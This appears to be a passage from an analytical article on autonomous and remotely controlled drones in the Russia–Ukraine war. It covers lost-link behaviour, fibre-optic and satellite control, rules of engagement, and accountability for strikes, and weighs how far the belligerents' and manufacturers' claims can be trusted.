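For decades, some loitering munitions have been able to find and attack radars without an operator. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, flies to a set area, circles, and dives on a radar whose signal matches one on its stored list. The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons transferred to the government side in Libya, but this does not show that it was used in an attack.

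Such a weapon can attack without a link to its operator, so jamming that link does not stop it. Limits set in advance also suit its task unusually well, because a radar can be identified by its signal more reliably than a truck can from a picture, and the radars that guide missiles differ from those at civilian airports.

Even with these limits, a list of radar types cannot always separate friend from enemy, because Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet air defence systems. A radar's signal also doesn't show whether there is a block of flats next to it. Planners have to judge the likely civilian harm when they set the attack area, possibly hours before the attack, and the enemy may move the radar in the meantime. If the crew switches the radar off, the munition has to wait, attack the last known position or crash.

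A CCA could use the same method against a fighter whose radar is on. But a fighter pilot can leave the radar off and rely on data from other aircraft, so a CCA that needed a radar signal to confirm its target would often have to hold its fire.

### Ways to keep the operator connected

Fibre-optic control is an alternative to autonomy for countering jamming. Both armies fly FPV drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them, which carries commands and video without any radio signal. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) cites Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's forces, as saying that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. The operator keeps release permission and can intervene until impact. The fibre adds weight, which shortens the flight and leaves less capacity for explosives.

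Satellite links do the same over longer distances. Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian supply routes in January 2026, mainly after developers began fitting many drones with Starlink terminals, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. These drones depend on a service that its owner can restrict and an enemy can try to disrupt.

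A jet cannot trail a cable for hundreds of kilometres, but satellite links and narrow radio beams are realistic options for CCAs. They weaken the claim that air forces must give up human approval in contested airspace. Aircraft with better links lose contact less often, so air forces can accept stricter lost-link behaviour. If the link fails in one attack out of 50, holding fire each time prevents only 2% of attacks, but if it fails in half of them, commanders will press for permission to attack that stays valid after contact is lost.

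### Published rules and responsibility

No armed force appears to have published rules of engagement for drones that continue an attack after losing their link. A lost link alone does not trigger the American requirement to end an engagement or seek more input. Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon in March 2025, and its military used "autonomous" for almost any uncrewed system, according to CSIS. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that a human should make the final decision where civilians or surrendering soldiers might be at risk. This principle does not specify how long before a strike the human may make that decision.

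Manufacturers set some limits. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it does not offer automatic fire. A representative told the BBC that the software might confuse Ukrainian and Russian soldiers, who may wear the same uniform. The company can enable automatic fire later, so the restriction depends on its business decision rather than a commander's, and no outsider can enforce it.

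Nasu holds that commanders are always responsible for the weapons they use, including those that work without supervision. This is legally right, but someone still has to prove what the commander knew. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson that appeared to target civilians deliberately. In eight cases, it matched witness accounts with videos on Russian military-linked Telegram channels, which showed that the operators knew what they were attacking. These operators controlled their drones through a working link. That control did not protect civilians, but the link also produced evidence against the operators.

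A drone without a link sends back no video, so investigators must examine earlier decisions. In the Zaporizhzhia case, people chose the petrol station, trained the software to find propane tanks, and approved a drone that nobody could recall. Tracing requires at least one of them to have understood the likely result, and the drone's readable software could help to show this. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts the software on its own drones so that Russia cannot copy it. This is sensible in a war, but it would prevent outside investigators from reading the software after a mistaken strike. An air force could maintain secrecy and still allow investigations by encrypting the records and giving a military prosecutor a copy of the key.

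### Secrecy, propaganda and makers' claims

Each source on these drones has something to gain. Ukraine wants other countries to keep Western computer chips out of Russia, so it benefits from publicity about a Russian attack drone with an American processor. Russia has reason to exaggerate how advanced its weapons are, and both armies conceal failures. These interests do not make their claims false, but a claim deserves more trust when it goes against the speaker's interest. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) sensibly treated the first Ukrainian claims about the V2U as conditional, and the later drones without modems made those claims more credible.

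Manufacturers have a commercial interest in the claims they make about their drones. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet loitering munition, said that Lancets had hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, and the company's reported upgrades suggested that AI was guiding the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human operator. Outsiders could check this claim because a video existed, but they cannot check the claims about the 10,000 Hornets.

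The physical evidence is also a biased sample. Investigators mostly examine drones that crashed, missed or were shot down, since those that explode on their targets leave less to study. A drone that lost its link, found no valid target and crashed in an empty field would be an example of limits set before launch working, but nobody is likely to report it.

Both armies could produce a much more useful figure from their own records by taking the attacks in which the link failed after the operator had approved a target and counting how often the drone hit something else. They could also show operators any video recovered from those drones and ask how many of the attacks they would have cancelled. Neither has published such a count.
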